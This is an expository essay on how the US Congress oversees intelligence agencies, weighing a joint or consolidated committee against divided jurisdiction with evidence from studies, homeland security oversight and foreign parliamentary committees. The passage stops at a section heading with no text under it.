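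Democrats won the House in 2006, and in January 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi's majority created the Select Intelligence Oversight Panel, with ten members from the Appropriations Committee and three from the intelligence committee. The panel studied the intelligence budget and held hearings, then made recommendations to the Defense subcommittee of Appropriations. This let authorizers and appropriators share expertise, but the subcommittee still wrote the spending bill.

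Roemer told senators in November 2007 that several House members thought the panel was working well and that more staff and members were doing oversight. The public can't easily check whether the panel changed any program's funding, because the amounts were classified. When Republicans regained the House in January 2011, they left the panel out of the new rules, ending it after four years. The panel depended on rules that each new House adopts, so the incoming majority could end it without passing a law or even holding a separate vote.

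In December 2005, the commissioners gave Congress a D for its reform of intelligence oversight. Two years later, Hamilton still preferred a single committee with both authorizing and appropriating powers, but told senators, "We can also count votes." He and Kean were willing to settle for a separate appropriations subcommittee. They argued that it had become easier to create because the government had just published the total for national intelligence, $43.5 billion, and no longer needed to hide it in the defense budget. Rockefeller doubted that the appropriators cared much about that.

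In August, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) credited the commission's findings with "significant changes" in congressional oversight. That phrase fairly describes the end of Senate term limits and the new oversight subcommittees, but after 22 years neither chamber has adopted either design the commissioners considered necessary.

### The arguments over joining the chambers

Supporters of a joint committee argued that officials would be more candid with one small group than with two larger ones, and would spend less time repeating their testimony. In 2004 the two existing committees had 37 seats in total, more than twice as many as an 18-member joint committee would have had. Kaiser also lists the hope that members would take their responsibility more seriously if they knew there was no other authorizing committee. This free-riding argument, discussed earlier, is the best reason to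 think one committee could do more than two.

Opponents answered that Congress would lose a second opinion from members with different voters and election schedules. The two intelligence committees, for example, both reviewed Russian interference in the 2016 election and disagreed about its aim. In 2018 the House committee's Republican majority disputed the intelligence agencies' judgment that Russia's president had wanted Donald Trump to win, while the Senate committee, also under Republican control, endorsed it. A joint committee would probably have published one answer or none, and the public would have had less reason to look at the evidence closely.

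Bob Graham of Florida, who had chaired the Senate intelligence committee and helped lead a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks, was once attracted to a permanent merger of the House and Senate intelligence committees. He told the Senate in 2004 that he had changed his mind. Four congressional committees had some responsibility for examining the case for war with Iraq, he said, and only the Senate intelligence committee had asked hard questions. He concluded that having four made it less likely that all of them would be negligent. But in his example three committees failed at the same time, and the Senate committee published its findings in July 2004, more than a year after the invasion. The example is a stronger argument for having a second investigator than for having four. Graham's September 11 inquiry also shows that the House and Senate committees can work together without merging.

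Another objection was that good members would avoid a joint committee. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," a senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call in 2004. But today's joint committees have low status because, unlike the JCAE, they can't send bills to the floor. A more lasting problem is that representatives would have less chance of a seat than senators. If each chamber had nine seats, 9 percent of senators could serve but only about 2 percent of representatives.

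Some of the difficulties are practical. Only the Senate confirms presidential nominees, so the committee's House members would have no vote on them, as on the JCAE. Many proposals would have rotated the chair between the chambers every year or two, which would make it hard for a chair to develop the authority that Clinton Anderson used against Lewis Strauss.

Deadlock is harder to solve, and the commission's rule on party balance would have made it worse. A party can have a one-seat majority on a committee of seven or nine. But a joint committee with equal numbers from each chamber has an even number of members, so if they all belong to one of two parties, neither party can lead by exactly one seat. Applied to the whole committee, the rule would therefore require a permanent tie. If Congress applied it to each chamber's members separately, the committee, like the JCAE, would be tied whenever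 different parties controlled the House and Senate. That has happened in eight of the 25 Congresses since 1977, counting the one that began in 2001, when control of the Senate changed partway through.

When different parties control the House and Senate, passing laws is already hard, so a tied committee might not block many more bills. It would hinder investigations more, because today the majority in either chamber can investigate without the other chamber's consent. In December 2012, when Democrats led the Senate and Republicans led the House, the Senate intelligence committee approved its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program by 9 votes to 6, with only one Republican in favor. On a tied joint committee, Republicans could have blocked the report by all voting against it. Congress could reduce this danger by letting each party's members demand documents and publish findings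 on their own, but that would give up some of the unity that makes a joint committee attractive.

### Principle and interest

The commissioners expected members' self-interest to defeat their proposals. They wrote that committee assignments are almost as important to members as the maps of their districts. Plenty of evidence supports them. Twenty-eight of the 29 members of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted against McCain's amendment, and only Mike DeWine of Ohio voted for it. Inouye warned that appropriators who lost their role in intelligence would be less willing to help the agencies, since it is "human nature" for chairs to care about programs in their own jurisdiction. The Appropriations Committee then declined to create even a subcommittee that it would have controlled.

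Senators also protected their committees' jurisdiction over homeland security, where the power to appropriate was not at stake. The commission wanted one main committee in each chamber to oversee the new Department of Homeland Security, because the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. S.Res. 445 named a main committee in the Senate, but left the Coast Guard, airport security and much of immigration with other committees. Collins, who would chair it, calculated that it would have exclusive jurisdiction over less than 38 percent of the department's budget and 8 percent of its employees. Stevens disputed her budget figure, but not that large agencies had been left out.

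Members' desire to protect their committees' power can't explain the whole result, however. Without the appropriators' votes, McCain's amendment would still have lost, 46 to 22. More surprisingly, members of the intelligence committee voted 10 to 5 against increasing their own power. Four of the ten opponents also sat on Appropriations and two led Armed Services, so they had other positions to protect. The other four, including Rockefeller and Ron Wyden, had no such obvious reason.

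Rockefeller's vote is particularly hard to explain by self-interest. Two months later, he, Wyden and two other senators who had voted no refused to sign the intelligence authorization because they couldn't stop the stealth satellite. By 2007, Rockefeller found the idea of a combined committee "deeply attractive," but he worried that another lopsided defeat would weaken his committee in everyday dealings with the appropriators. He also thought that supporters of consolidation had misjudged the main problem. His committee could usually work things out with other senators, he said, but it could do nothing when the White House withheld information. Hamilton replied that the way to get the information was to withhold money, a power the Senate had refused to give Rockefeller's committee.

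Opponents' most consistent argument of principle was that secret programs need more than one set of watchers because the public can't watch them. Carl Levin of Michigan, who sat on the intelligence committee, made this argument, and Inouye supported it by pointing out that Stevens had discovered a fund that the National Reconnaissance Office had built up without Congress's knowledge. The argument can be sound even though the people making it also benefited from it. It applies more strongly to a joint committee than to McCain's amendment, which would have let the House keep its own authorizers and appropriators.

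## What statistical studies of divided oversight have found

The senators who argued over intelligence committees in 2004 relied mostly on experience, but political scientists have tried to measure whether Congress controls an agency better when more committees oversee it. In the broadest survey, officials overseen by more committees reported that Congress had less influence relative to the president. But the survey mainly covered ordinary agencies, and it can't show that the extra committees reduced Congress's influence.

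### More committees, less influence

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed officials who ran federal programs in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. About a third of the 6,690 people they approached (2,225) answered at least some questions. The respondents worked in 128 agencies and bureaus.

Each official estimated how many committees exercised "active oversight" of the agency, choosing from six options: none, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, and 9 or more. The most common answer was 3–4. Officials also rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over the agency's policy decisions. The researchers subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's to get a score from -4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House).

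The table shows how much the score moved toward the White House with each step up in the number of committees, such as from 1–2 to 3–4.

| Comparison | Change per step | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Between agencies, all officials | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Between agencies, career officials only | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Between officials in the same agency | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The first estimate is nearly a third of a standard deviation per step. Going from no committees to nine or more is five steps, which adds up to about 1.1 points. That is roughly the difference between an official who thinks both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one who thinks the White House has a good bit and Congress only "some." But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.44. The estimate within agencies is much smaller but harder to dismiss, because it compares people who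 work for the same organization.

An important agency may attract both committees and White House attention, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other. Clinton and colleagues controlled for each agency's importance to Bush, as well as the number of policy areas it worked in, its political leanings and its legal form, among other things. But they measured importance with a yes-or-no judgment based on one State of the Union speech and a newspaper's review of Bush's agenda, which may have missed a lot. Inside the Pentagon, for example, officials in politically prominent offices such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Missile Defense Agency reported seven to eight committees on average, while those in less visible offices such as the Defense Logistics Agency reported three to four.

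Causation could also run the other way, if committees start watching an agency because the White House has taken control of it. The researchers think this is unlikely because chamber rules fix committee jurisdictions in the short term. But they asked officials about active committees, and a chair can hold hearings without a rule change. They also found that officials who saw the White House becoming more involved did not report more committees. Officials in agencies that carried out Bush's priorities did report more, by about a third of a step.

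The "irony" in the article's subtitle is that the more Congress cares about a subject, judging by how many committees take it up, the less influence it may have. Members benefit from sitting on a committee with access to an agency because they can win grants for their districts or make speeches about a popular issue. But when many committees share oversight, Congress as a whole finds it harder to respond to a president who can act alone.

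Having more committees might weaken Congress because the committees disagree, or because coordinating them takes time even when they agree. The researchers tried to tell these explanations apart in 30 agencies, using members' votes to estimate each committee's political position. In 25 of the agencies, at least one committee was to the left of the agency's career staff and at least one to the right, so almost any change would have displeased somebody. Yet the researchers detected no effect from how far apart the committees were politically, while Congress still had less influence over agencies with more committees. They call this analysis speculative. If it is right, merging committees could help even when their members already agree.

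The study offers little evidence about most kinds of consolidation. It counts House and Senate committees together, and authorizers with appropriators, so it can't show what would happen if Congress merged House and Senate committees into joint ones or combined the power to authorize with the power to fund. Every agency has at least four committees, an authorizer and an appropriator in each chamber, so the result is a better guide to cutting eight committees to four than to replacing two intelligence committees with one. The 30 agencies named in the study include the military services but not the CIA or the National Security Agency.

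The study also measures influence rather than the quality of oversight. The JCAE would probably have scored very well on this measure, even in years when it did more to promote nuclear power than to check it. Being an independent commission also predicted influence more strongly than the number of committees did. Commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission scored 0.78 points closer to Congress than otherwise similar agencies, the equivalent of more than three steps in the number of committees.

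### Counting work behind closed doors

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart compared how many hearings fifteen House and Senate committees held in five years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. Over the whole period, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 at Foreign Relations and 241 at Commerce.

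These differences are large enough to raise suspicion, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The intelligence committees put most of their demands into a single authorization bill each year, so their bill count would be low even if they worked hard. The fifteen committees also didn't include Armed Services, whose mix of secret programs and annual legislation is the most similar to that of the intelligence committees.

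Closed hearings are difficult to count consistently. Senator Jay Rockefeller said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's November 2007 hearing that the committee had held more than 60 oversight hearings and meetings that year. That is far more than the House committee's 23 hearings in 2005, but Rockefeller was also counting meetings, in a different chamber and under a different majority. An outsider can't tell how much of the difference was additional oversight.

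Even an exact count of hearings would miss some of the most effective oversight. Zegart points out that officials may drop a plan because they expect hostile questions about it, which looks from the outside like no oversight. Staff also resolve problems by telephone. The count would also include long hearings in which officials reveal nothing useful. Hearings are still worth studying, because Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do. But closed hearings may have less effect because they can't embarrass an agency in public.

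Zegart also measured experience, by counting the members who served on a committee for ten years or more between 1975 and 2008.

| Chamber | Armed Services | Banking | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 30% | 31% | 15% |
| House | 32% | 23% | 5% |

Much of this gap comes from term limits, which forced most intelligence committee members out before they had served ten years. The gap is good evidence that term limits reduced Congress's expertise, but it doesn't show that having fewer committees would restore that expertise.

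Zegart, who also wrote with Julie Quinn about an "electoral disconnection" in intelligence oversight, argues that members have little reason to stay on the intelligence committees anyway. Only 4 percent of the interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with foreign policy, and intelligence has even fewer organized supporters. A company that builds a secret satellite can't campaign for it as openly as one that builds a fighter plane. The committees' standing in Congress has also fallen. In 1987, 73 percent of the Senate committee's members held a senior post elsewhere in the chamber, such as a party leadership position, a committee chair or a seat on Appropriations, but by 2007 only 33 percent did.

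Staff numbers matter too, because members rely on staff to read the classified documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee had 40 full-time staff in 1977 and 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services staff grew by 59 percent. Appropriations staff had even more to cover. The Senate's Defense appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion in fiscal year 2010, or about $91 billion each, compared with a median of about $25 billion across the appropriations subcommittees. Dollars per person is a crude measure, since military pay costs a lot but needs little investigation. Even so, seven people could examine only a few secret programs closely, which weakens the argument that appropriators provide a real second check.

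None of these figures tests whether separating authorization from appropriation caused the weakness, because the other committees in Zegart's comparison didn't control appropriations either. Her evidence that it did comes mainly from her interviews with more than 80 officials, legislators and staff, many of whom described agencies going around the intelligence committees to the appropriators.

Her 2007 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee included two cases that bear more directly on divided jurisdiction. In the late 1990s, no committee seriously examined the FBI's struggling effort to reform its counterterrorism work. The intelligence and judiciary committees each thought the subject belonged to the other. In 1992 and 1996, the two intelligence committees sought sweeping reforms of the intelligence agencies, but the Defense Department and members of the Armed Services Committees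 defeated the bills. The 9/11 Commission needed examples like the second to support its case for stronger committees, although this one doesn't establish that the reforms would have prevented the attacks.

### Homeland security and its hundred overseers

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the standard example of fragmented oversight. Congress created it in 2002 from 22 agencies, and many of the committees that had overseen those agencies continued to claim jurisdiction over them. People often say that about 100 committees and subcommittees oversee the department, but the number depends on what they include. Published counts include those from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014), the think tanks Heritage Foundation and Atlantic Council (2020), and the political science site Good Authority, in *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021).

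| Date | Number | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 88 | Committees and subcommittees | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| About 2010 | 108 | Committees, subcommittees and commissions | Heritage Foundation |
| 2011–2013 | 92 | Committees and subcommittees | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 2011–2013 | 119 | Those 92, plus 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
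| December 2020 | More than 90 | Committees and subcommittees | Atlantic Council |
| October 2021 | More than 90 | Committees and subcommittees | Good Authority |

The count barely changed in 17 years if it includes only committees and subcommittees. The higher totals include groups such as caucuses, which are informal associations of members and have no jurisdiction. Two new Congresses have organized since the 2021 count, so it may be out of date. A new count could start with the House Oversight Committee's *Authorization and Oversight Plans for All House Committees* (2025), which covers the current Congress.

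Counting subcommittees also makes oversight look more divided than it is. The House Homeland Security Committee lists six subcommittees and a task force, so it alone could count as eight panels. DHS officials surveyed by Clinton and colleagues said, on average, that seven to eight committees were actively overseeing their work. That is far fewer than 100, though still among the highest figures for any agency.

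The Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force's *Task Force Report on Streamlining and Consolidating Congressional Oversight* (2013) has the best data on the burden of this oversight. During the Congress of 2011 to 2013, DHS officials took part in 289 hearings and more than 4,300 briefings and other meetings, with about 40 of the latter a week. The hearings involved 28 committees, caucuses and commissions. The task force grouped subcommittees with their parent committees, so other panels may also have been active.

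DHS supplied these numbers and had an interest in emphasizing the burden, but a comparison with the Department of Veterans Affairs suggests the burden was unusual. In 2007 and 2008, officials from Veterans Affairs, which is similar in size, testified at half as many hearings as DHS officials and gave less than a tenth as many briefings.

In 2009, DHS spent about 66 work-years and $10 million answering Congress. That is small for a department in which the Transportation Security Administration alone had 61,000 employees. The greater burden probably falls on a few senior officials, whose time is harder to replace.

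The task force had much less evidence that the arrangement damaged policy. It noted that Congress did not pass a comprehensive authorization bill for DHS in the department's first ten years, which left many decisions to appropriators and the executive branch. It also blamed overlapping committees for the failure of cybersecurity legislation. In 2012, four House committees had competing bills that would have put different agencies in charge, and none became law. The overlap may have delayed action, but Congress did act while jurisdiction was still divided. In 2015 it passed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, and in 2018 it created a cybersecurity agency inside DHS.

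Former senator Bob Graham, who had argued in 2004 for several overseers of intelligence, told the task force that having several overseers of biological threats had done harm. The government had a list of 75 dangerous agents, but experts thought only about a dozen needed close attention. Graham said a bill to set priorities failed largely because committees disagreed about whether DHS or the health department should manage the list. His account is plausible, and he was closely involved, but nobody compared it with how a single committee handled a similar dispute.

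The Sunnylands-Aspen Institute Task Force cited an early version of the Clinton, Lewis and Selin study to show that fragmentation weakens Congress, so the two don't count as independent evidence. Most of the task force's other evidence came from interviews with its own members, including the 9/11 Commission's leaders, who had recommended consolidation nine years earlier. The National Interest's *The Importance and Limits of Congressional Oversight* argues more modestly that consolidation would be an improvement but would mostly just reduce the burden on senior officials.

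Congress could reduce some of that burden without moving jurisdiction. In 2021, ten House committee chairs agreed to work together on regular authorization bills for DHS, according to Defense Daily's *House Chairs Agree To Work More Closely With Homeland Security Committee*. The agreement left every committee's jurisdiction unchanged.

### When overlap might help

Research on how committees use hearings to claim territory gives some support to overlap. Competition for territory, such as Interior's move into nuclear power in the 1970s, can produce investigations that a committee with unchallenged jurisdiction might never start. Clinton and colleagues also cite work by Joel Aberbach and others who argue that additional committees can strengthen Congress if they examine different parts of an agency's work and have their own sources of information. The survey couldn't test this because officials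 reported how many committees were active but not whether those committees asked different questions.

More investigations don't necessarily mean better ones. Selin and Moore (2023) note in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that researchers have found partisan, individual, institutional and policy motives for investigations. If the number of hearings rises after an election, the new majority may only want to embarrass the president. Competition between committees for jurisdiction would also produce fewer hearings on secret programs than on public ones, because a committee can't claim a subject it doesn't know exists.

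### A better test

A stronger study would measure whether overseers found problems, rather than how busy or influential they were. Researchers with the necessary clearances could start with failures that inspectors general, courts or declassified records later confirmed. For each failure, they would record when the problem began, when each committee first received relevant information, when anyone asked about it, and whether the agency changed course. This would include failures that every committee missed, which hearing counts leave out, but it would still omit problems that nobody has discovered.

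Researchers can use changes in jurisdiction to separate the effect of committees from the importance of an agency. For example, the House consolidated jurisdiction over reactor regulation in 1995, while the Senate kept its existing arrangement. Researchers could compare how quickly each chamber noticed problems at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before and after the change. If, say, the average delay fell from 12 months to 8 in the House and from 12 to 10 in the Senate, the extra two months' improvement in the House would be a rough estimate of the effect of consolidation. But control of both chambers had just changed, and one agency would provide too few cases for much confidence.

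Congress could learn more by running an experiment. The intelligence committees might choose half of their classified reports at random and have cleared staff from a second committee review them too, without seeing the first team's conclusions. Suppose the first team found 20 real problems in those reports, the second found 15, and 10 were on both lists. Together they would have found 25. If the teams worked independently, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, so the first team alone would have missed about 10 problems and the two together about five.

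If both teams tended to miss the same problems, the estimate would be too low. The committees could check for this by giving some second teams direct access to the program's engineers and records. If those teams found many more problems than teams that read only the reports, Congress would have evidence that better access would improve oversight more than additional overseers would.

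## Single intelligence committees in other democracies

Congress hasn't tried a single intelligence committee, but several other democracies have long relied on one parliamentary body to oversee their secret services. In Britain, Germany and Canada, these bodies have uncovered things that most legislators and the public didn't know. But each depends on the government, or on the majority that keeps the government in office, for things such as its members' seats, its witnesses or permission to publish.

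None of them is a combined committee of the kind the 9/11 Commission proposed. The table compares them with similar bodies in Australia, France and Italy. The German entries describe the rules before the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passed a large reform of intelligence law in November 2026.

| Country | Members | Who appoints them | Access to operations | Control of money | Power to publish |
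|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nine, from both Houses | Each House, from the prime minister's nominees | Mainly finished operations | None | Prime minister can remove secrets |
| Germany | Nine seats, all from the Bundestag | The Bundestag, by absolute majority | Files, staff and premises, with exceptions | A separate body approves budgets | Reports to the Bundestag; two-thirds can vote to comment on current matters |
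| Canada | Up to three senators and eight members of the Commons | Cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation | Broad, but ministers can block reviews of current operations | None | Prime minister can remove secrets |
| Australia | Senators and representatives, with a government majority | Each chamber, from the government's nominees | None | Reviews spending but can't change it | Must consult ministers about secrets first |
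| France | Four deputies and four senators | Half sit automatically as committee chairs; chamber presidents choose the rest | Not current operations | Four members audit secret funds | Public report without secrets |
| Italy | Five deputies and five senators, half from the opposition | Presidents of the two chambers | Officials can withhold details of current operations | Reviews spending but can't change it | Reports to both chambers without secrets |

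### Britain's committee and the prime minister

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees Britain's domestic security service (MI5), foreign intelligence service (MI6) and communications intelligence agency (GCHQ). Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates the nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and the House of Commons and House of Lords appoint them. Ministers can't serve, and the members elect their own chair.

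That last rule let the committee defy Prime Minister Boris Johnson in July 2020. His office wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to become chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition members' votes. The Conservatives suspended Lewis from their parliamentary group for several months. Less than a week after the vote, the committee published its predecessor's report on Russian interference in British politics. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the report had been due in March 2019 but didn't appear until after that December's election. The report's conclusions, rather than any secrets in it, seem to have caused the delay.

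The committee must submit each report to the prime minister before giving it to Parliament, so the prime minister can delay it. The committee must also leave out anything that the prime minister, after consulting it, thinks would harm the agencies' work. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the committee marks each deletion with asterisks so readers can see where text is missing. If the committee rejects a deletion that an agency considers vital, the agency's head must argue for it in person.

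The law also limits what the committee can examine. It can look into an operation if the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended and is of significant national interest. Otherwise it can do so only if the prime minister asks it to or if officials volunteer the information.

The committee's hardest test was its inquiry into the treatment of prisoners after September 11, most of them held by the United States. British officers took part in an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 interviews with them. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), members heard 50 hours of testimony and reviewed about 40,000 documents. They also asked to question officers who had been on the ground, but Prime Minister Theresa May imposed restrictions that left only four possible witnesses, none of whom could discuss specific cases. The committee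 decided it could not produce a credible report on those terms, so it closed the inquiry and published what it had.

The documents alone had revealed a lot. The table shows some of the findings, and one case can appear in several rows. "Rendition" means moving a prisoner to another country outside the normal legal process.

| What British personnel did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Supplied questions or intelligence when they knew of mistreatment or should have suspected it | 232 |
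| Received intelligence from prisoners when they knew of mistreatment or should have suspected it | 198 |
| Heard from foreign services about apparent mistreatment | 128 |
| Suggested, planned or agreed to renditions that others proposed | 28 |
| Witnessed mistreatment | 13 |
| Paid, or offered to pay, toward a rendition | 3 |

The committee found no evidence that British officers had physically mistreated prisoners themselves, but it uncovered material that no previous inquiry had seen. In 2007 the committee's earlier members had reported no evidence that the agencies were complicit in "extraordinary" renditions, those that risk torture. Britain had one committee both times, so the number of committees can't explain the difference. The later members had more documents and, under the 2013 act, a stronger right to demand them. Their work remained unfinished because in 2019 the government decided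 against a separate inquiry led by a judge.

### A dispute over staff

The committee's staff work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. This became awkward in 2013, when the committee began overseeing two units of that department. Both sides agreed that the staff should move out of the department, but the move never happened. The Cabinet Office also cut the committee's budget from £1.84 million in 2013 to £1.425 million in 2024–25. The table compares the committee's staff with those of three of the smaller organizations it oversees.

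| Organization | Staff in 2013 | Latest figure in the annual report |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's office | 15.1 | 9 |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

These three organizations had about 43 employees for each member of the committee's staff in 2013 and about 175 by the time of the report. These figures exclude MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which are much larger.

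In May 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, made the dispute public in an Intelligence and Security Committee statement about an "oversight crisis." The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference* reports that he accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for the committee's independence. Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), which reprints parliamentary answers, shows that a Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had agreed to the extra budget and staff the committee wanted. Making the office independent is harder, and the committee expects it to require a change to the 2013 act.

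The committee's remit is also out of date. Beyond the three agencies, it oversees the parts of government listed in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister, and as of early 2025 that list had not changed since 2013. Some intelligence work has since moved to other departments. No other parliamentary committee has regular access to such secrets, so Parliament cannot effectively scrutinize work outside the list.

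Elections create another gap. The committee ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved on May 30, 2024, and the new Parliament took 200 days, until December 16, to appoint its successor. The gap delayed the committee's report on Iran, which members had finished in November 2023 but which didn't appear until July 2025. If one of the two American intelligence committees were appointed this slowly, the other would still be at work.

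### Germany's separate check on money

Article 45d of Germany's constitution requires the Bundestag to appoint a Parliamentary Control Panel, which oversees the federal foreign, domestic and military intelligence services. According to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium (PKGr)* (2025), the government must inform the panel about the services' general activities and any events of particular importance. Since 2009 the panel has also been able to read files, question staff and enter the services' premises. Lawmakers reviewed these rights in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Kontrolle der Nachrichtendienste* (2016).

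A second confidential body, the *Vertrauensgremium*, approves the services' budgets rather than the panel. Its members come from the Bundestag's budget committee. Since 1986 it has approved the secret spending plans and checked during the year how the services use the money. The rest of the budget committee learns only the totals, according to *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook. In 1999 lawmakers gave the control panel a stronger role in budget decisions but kept the two bodies separate.

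Germany therefore has a second check on secret money without telling many more people. In the parliamentary term that ended in 2025, each body had 13 seats, so the two together had at most 26 members. Each party also held as many seats on one as on the other, so the budget body could bring financial expertise to a program but was unlikely to bring a different political view. The public can't easily judge how well the budget body works, because its decisions are secret.

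Legal review is also separate in the arrangement the handbook describes. A G10 Commission decides whether the services may intercept letters, calls and messages, and it handles citizens' complaints. The control panel appoints the commission's five members and five deputies, who don't have to be legislators. Unlike the panel, the commission can stop an individual act of surveillance.

The majority in the Bundestag has a great deal of power over who sits on the panel, because each member needs the votes of an absolute majority of the whole chamber (Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, *Geschäftsordnung*, 2018). In June 2025, parties put forward nine candidates (Bundestag, *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes*, 2025). Only six won, according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper. Both candidates from the far-right Alternative for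 Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, were defeated, as was the Left's only candidate. Five of the six winners came from the governing coalition and one from the Greens.

Members had a serious reason to reject the AfD's candidates, who would have helped oversee the domestic service while it was investigating their party. But the same rule would let a majority keep out an opposition party that was merely inconvenient. In 1986 the Constitutional Court upheld the similar exclusion of the Greens from the budget body. According to an expert statement on the Bundestag's website, the judges accepted the departure from proportional seats only because the arrangement gave parliament more real control. The AfD tried again with the same two candidates in May 2026, as the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2026) records.

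### A panel that doesn't have the last word

In 2005, the press reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied on journalists to find their sources. The control panel appointed a former judge, Gerhard Schäfer, who produced a 179-page report in 2006. A committee of inquiry then examined the affair between 2006 and 2009, according to *Zum Verhältnis vom PKGr und anderen Ausschüssen und Gremien*, a note by the Bundestag's research service. The panel investigated seriously, but only after journalists had exposed the spying, some of which dated back to the 1990s.

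The second investigation was possible because the panel is not the only parliamentary body that can investigate the intelligence services. Section 1 of its governing law, the *Kontrollgremiumgesetz* (text on lexmea), leaves the rights of the Bundestag and its other committees intact. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can normally force a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and demand documents. A minority that can't win a seat on the panel may therefore still be able to start an investigation.

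This mattered again in 2015, when an inquiry into American surveillance led to the discovery that the BND had used search terms from the US National Security Agency to spy on European targets. The BND had not told the control panel, Germany's main overseer. The panel had strong legal rights to information but didn't know what to ask for. The temporary committee running the inquiry had a narrower subject and did better.

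Lawmakers responded in 2016 by giving the panel a permanent commissioner to investigate on its behalf and by requiring the service chiefs to testify in public once a year. Public hearings let legislators question officials, but they can just as easily help officials make their case. At the tenth of these hearings, in October 2026, the chiefs asked for much broader powers. Leisegang (2026), in *Operieren in der Grauzone*, a report for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, complained that the consequences for basic rights had become a side issue.

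The chiefs soon got much of what they wanted. On November 13 the Bundestag passed a reform meant to strengthen the foreign and domestic services, according to Hausding's report for the parliament, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026). Rath (2026), in *BND und Verfassungsschutz*, described new "operational powers" and warnings from both the AfD and the Left about a "secret police." Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, had argued in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) that the government's bill also weakened independent oversight, though it's too early to know whether he was right.

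### Canada's committee inside the executive

A 2017 law placed Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians within the executive, so it isn't a committee of Parliament, although its members come from both chambers. The prime minister recommends members to the cabinet and chooses the chair. The governing party can hold no more than five of the eight seats for members of the House of Commons. Members need security clearances, and Parliament wrote the law so that they couldn't claim parliamentary privilege if they revealed a secret.

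In return, members can review national security work in any department, which avoids the British problem of an outdated list. Their access still has limits. They can't see cabinet papers, for example, and a minister can block a review of a current operation by deciding that the review would harm national security.

The committee's position within the executive led to a dispute with the House of Commons in 2021. The House had demanded documents about two scientists dismissed from a high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The government gave the documents to the committee instead, and the Speaker ruled that this didn't satisfy the House's order because the committee wasn't part of Parliament. The Conservatives, the largest opposition party, withdrew their members from the committee in protest.

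The committee faced a harder test in June 2024, when it published a report on foreign interference. It had found intelligence that some members of Parliament were "semi-witting or witting" participants in other countries' efforts to influence Canadian politics. The public version named nobody, so every member was under suspicion. Two party leaders with security clearances read the full report and disagreed about what it meant. Elizabeth May of the Greens was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before.

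Marie-Josée Hogue, a judge leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, examined the same allegations. In January 2025 she reported finding some concerning conduct but no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She also concluded that the committee had made some errors and stated some findings more firmly than the intelligence justified. A second overseer thus corrected an apparent false alarm, which the committee members' colleagues couldn't have done without access to the evidence.

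### Australia, France and Italy

Australia's joint committee examines the intelligence agencies' spending and administration and reviews many national security bills, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations. An independent inspector-general reviews those and can compel officials to testify. This keeps operational secrets with professional investigators, but legislators must rely on the inspector-general to tell them when an operation shows that a policy is wrong.

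In France, the chairs of the law and defense committees in both chambers automatically sit on the eight-member intelligence delegation, so people responsible for related subjects hear about intelligence directly. Four of the delegation's members also audit the services' secret funds after the services have spent the money.

Italy has gone furthest to keep the government from controlling its committee. Five of the ten members, including the chair, must come from the opposition. The rule became hard to apply in 2021, when the League joined a broad coalition while one of its members, Raffaele Volpi, was chair. The parties argued for months before Volpi resigned. The committee's even split resembles the tie that the 9/11 Commission's rule would have produced on a joint committee in Congress. But a deadlock does less harm in Italy because the committee doesn't have to pass an annual bill.

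### What carries over to Congress

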